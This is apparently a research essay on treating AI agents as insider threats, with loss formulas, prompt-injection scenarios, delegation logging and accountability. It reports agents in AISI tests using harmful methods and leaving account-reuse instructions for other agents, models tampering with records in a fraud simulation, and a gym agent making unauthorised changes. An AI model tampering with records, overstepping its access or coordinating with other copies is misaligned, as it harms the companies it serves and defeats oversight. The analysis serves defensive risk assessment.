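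The 10 runs out of 122 can't serve as a rate for agents at work, because the conditions were unusual and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort. The time taken to stop the activity is more informative, and most of it was spent detecting the problem. The activity began on 25 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

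The agents were trying to complete the task AISI had set, so "harmful aim" describes their methods better than their goal. This matters for prevention because an employer who suspects a thief can look for a motive, such as debt, but the owner of an agent should also ask whether the assigned task could be done honestly.

### From one incident to a yearly loss

The damage before a stop measures one incident. To compare an agent with an employee over a year, the shop also needs to know how often incidents begin and what they cost:

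yearly loss = f × D × v × u.

Here f is the number of bad starts a year, D is the average number of records damaged before the stop, v is the average cost of a damaged record, and u is the share of damaged records that the company cannot recover. As before, D is the smaller of the number of records within reach and the rate of damage multiplied by the time to stop.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the employee and the agent each have two bad starts a year, each damaged record costs $20, and the shop fails to recover a quarter of the damaged records. As in the earlier example, the employee wrongly changes one record every two minutes and damages 240 before the shop stops her. The agent runs as 50 copies, each changing two records a minute. If all the copies fail together and the shop stops them after 30 minutes, they damage 3,000 records.

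Employee: 2 × 240 × $20 × 0.25 = $2,400 a year.

Agent: 2 × 3,000 × $20 × 0.25 = $30,000 a year.

The next table changes one of the agent's inputs at a time.

| Change | Records damaged per bad start | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| One bad start every two years | 3,000 | $7,500 |
| The shop stops the agent after 5 minutes | 500 | $5,000 |
| The account reaches only 1,000 records | 1,000 | $10,000 |
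| A damaged record costs $5 | 3,000 | $7,500 |
| The shop recovers all but 5 percent | 3,000 | $6,000 |
| Only one of the 50 copies fails each time | 60 | $600 |

Only the last change makes the agent's loss smaller than the employee's. For fewer bad starts alone to bring the agent's loss down to her $2,400, it could have only one about every six years. Reducing its reach helps only if it can reach fewer than 3,000 records.

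Comparing one account with another is partly unfair to the agent, because its 50 copies handle as many complaints an hour as 200 employees. At the rate above, those employees would together lose $480,000 a year. The agent therefore loses one-sixteenth as much per complaint, assuming it still has only two bad starts a year while reading 200 times as many messages as one employee. That assumption is doubtful for prompt injection, because every message gives an attacker another chance.

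### A case in which the employee is the greater risk

An employee who steals data slowly can do more damage than an agent that leaks it quickly. Suppose a shop automatically blocks any account that exports more than 500 customer records in a day. Once in ten years, an employee steals customer data to sell. She exports 50 records a day for 200 working days, which keeps her below the limit, and takes 10,000 in total. Once a year, injected text makes the agent export 100 records a minute, and the block stops it after about 500. Neither loss can be reversed, but over ten years the agent leaks about 5,000 records, half as many as the employee takes.

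Employee: 0.1 × 10,000 × $20 × 1 = $20,000 a year.

Agent: 1 × 500 × $20 × 1 = $10,000 a year.

The employee causes twice the losses, even though her thefts are ten times rarer, because she knows the limit and can wait. An attacker who knew the limit could also tell the agent to steal slowly, but the injected text would have to keep influencing the agent for months, either through its stored notes or through a steady supply of new messages.

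### Averages and copies that fail together

The formula multiplies averages, so its answer is too low when the inputs rise together. Suppose half of the agent's incidents last 10 minutes and the shop recovers everything, while the other half last 50 minutes and the shop loses half of the damaged records. The averages are still 30 minutes and a quarter of damaged records lost, so the formula gives 750 unrecovered records per incident. The true average is 1,250, because the long incidents damage more records and are harder to reverse.

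An average also doesn't show whether losses come all at once or a little at a time. The agent's $30,000 could come from two incidents of $15,000, each involving all 50 copies, or from 100 incidents of $300, if each copy failed on its own twice a year. The shop can absorb a $300 loss during an ordinary week. If all the copies fail at once, it may not have enough cash to cover the loss or enough staff to repair the records, and other companies that use the same model may need help on the same day.

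The evidence that copies of a model fail in the same way is limited. In the fraud simulation by Lynch and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, but GPT-5.5 did so in 13 of 20. In one run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors after the founder told it to stop. Copies of one model can therefore react differently to nearly the same situation. Employees can also fail together, for example when a badly worded policy misleads a whole department.

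Copies can also influence one another. During the AISI tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left. An estimate that treats each run as independent would not account for this influence.

### Who answers for an agent's action

The formula gives the size of a loss but not who is responsible for it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that when an agent acts for an employee, services often log its requests exactly as they would log hers. If she denies issuing a refund, the shop cannot tell from the log whether she or the agent issued it. The paper recommends credentials that identify both the person who delegated the authority and the agent that used it. JSON Web Tokens, a common format for credentials, can already carry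 this information in a field called "act".

Logs of longer delegation chains need to record more than two names. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent passes a task to a second, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not which agent began the task. The paper proposes measuring attribution completeness, the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. If the shop can trace 900 of 1,000 refunds back to the worker who requested them, the figure is 90 percent. *AI Identity* (2026) claims that no production system can establish who authorised the final action after agents have repeatedly delegated to other agents.

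Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They conclude that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this form of accountability. The survey doesn't support a figure that high, because an organisation that can't trace actions in one environment may still be able to trace them in others.

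Even a complete delegation chain may not show who is responsible for an action. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a system that attributes each action to the delegation it ran under, whether or not the person who delegated the authority intended the action. If a stranger's text caused an agent to issue a refund, the log would still list the refund under the worker's delegation. The log would be correct about whose authority the agent used, but an investigator would need the text the model had read to find out why the agent issued the refund.

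*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that long chains of delegation can create an "accountability vacuum", since nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit agents several steps away. It proposes points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user to renew its authority. An agent has no money to pay damages, so in practice the company operating it would have to accept the liability.

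### The absence of deterrence

How often employees start to misuse their access depends partly on what happened after earlier cases. A worker who sees a colleague prosecuted for selling data may decide not to try it. Punishment cannot deter an agent directly, so it can reduce how often an agent starts to misuse its access only by influencing the people who build, configure or use it.

The law may not cover those people either. IBTimes UK reports that three offences in Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code cover conduct like that in the gym case, but all three require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had only asked for a place in a class. IBTimes UK found no reports of charges. A user who had seen an agent do this would find it harder to claim ignorance the next time, so the law may still give experienced users a reason to be careful.

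Training can partly replace deterrence, as the fall in blackmail by models since 2025 suggests. But fear of punishment can restrain an employee even in situations her employer never foresaw. A model's training may not carry over to such situations, so limits on its access matter more.

### Is an agent only a service account?

An engineer might object that an agent is just another program with a service account and needs no new threat model, and much of that objection is right. The payments service receives a token and a request, and applies the same checks whether the caller is an agent or a nightly billing program. Narrow tokens, spending caps, expiry dates and separate identities protect against both. A company that has neglected these controls will probably gain more from fixing them than from studying its model's behaviour.

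But the settings of a service account determine only what a program can do. To estimate a yearly loss, the shop also needs to know how often the program will misuse its access. The billing program won't take on a new task because a customer asked it to in a complaint, but the refund agent might. If the shop replaces the agent's model, the account will still allow the same actions, but how often the agent misuses it may change greatly. In the simulated fraud scenario, for example, one model always tampered with records and another never did.

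### Is "insider" the wrong word?

Another objection is that "insider" suggests a person who owes the company loyalty and has a motive for betraying it. Pistillo and colleagues answer that the official definitions require only authorised access and actions that can cause damage.

The objection is still right about how companies look for insiders. Pistillo and colleagues want to adapt established measures, including early engagement with people who seem to be heading toward a harmful act. A manager can talk to a resentful employee about her grievance, but the gym agent had no known grievance to discover. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, treats the gym case as an example of an "AI genie". In stories, a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted, which fits Andrew's experience well. The comparison fits prompt injection less well, because a stranger makes the wish. It also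 doesn't cover cases like PocketOS, where the agent apparently acted on a false belief about the system.

The term "insider" is therefore useful for deciding how much access to give an agent, but misleading as an explanation of what the agent did. It would be a better explanation if models kept goals of their own from one task to the next, as an employee can keep a grievance. The AISI runs are not evidence of this, because the agents were pursuing the challenge AISI had given them.
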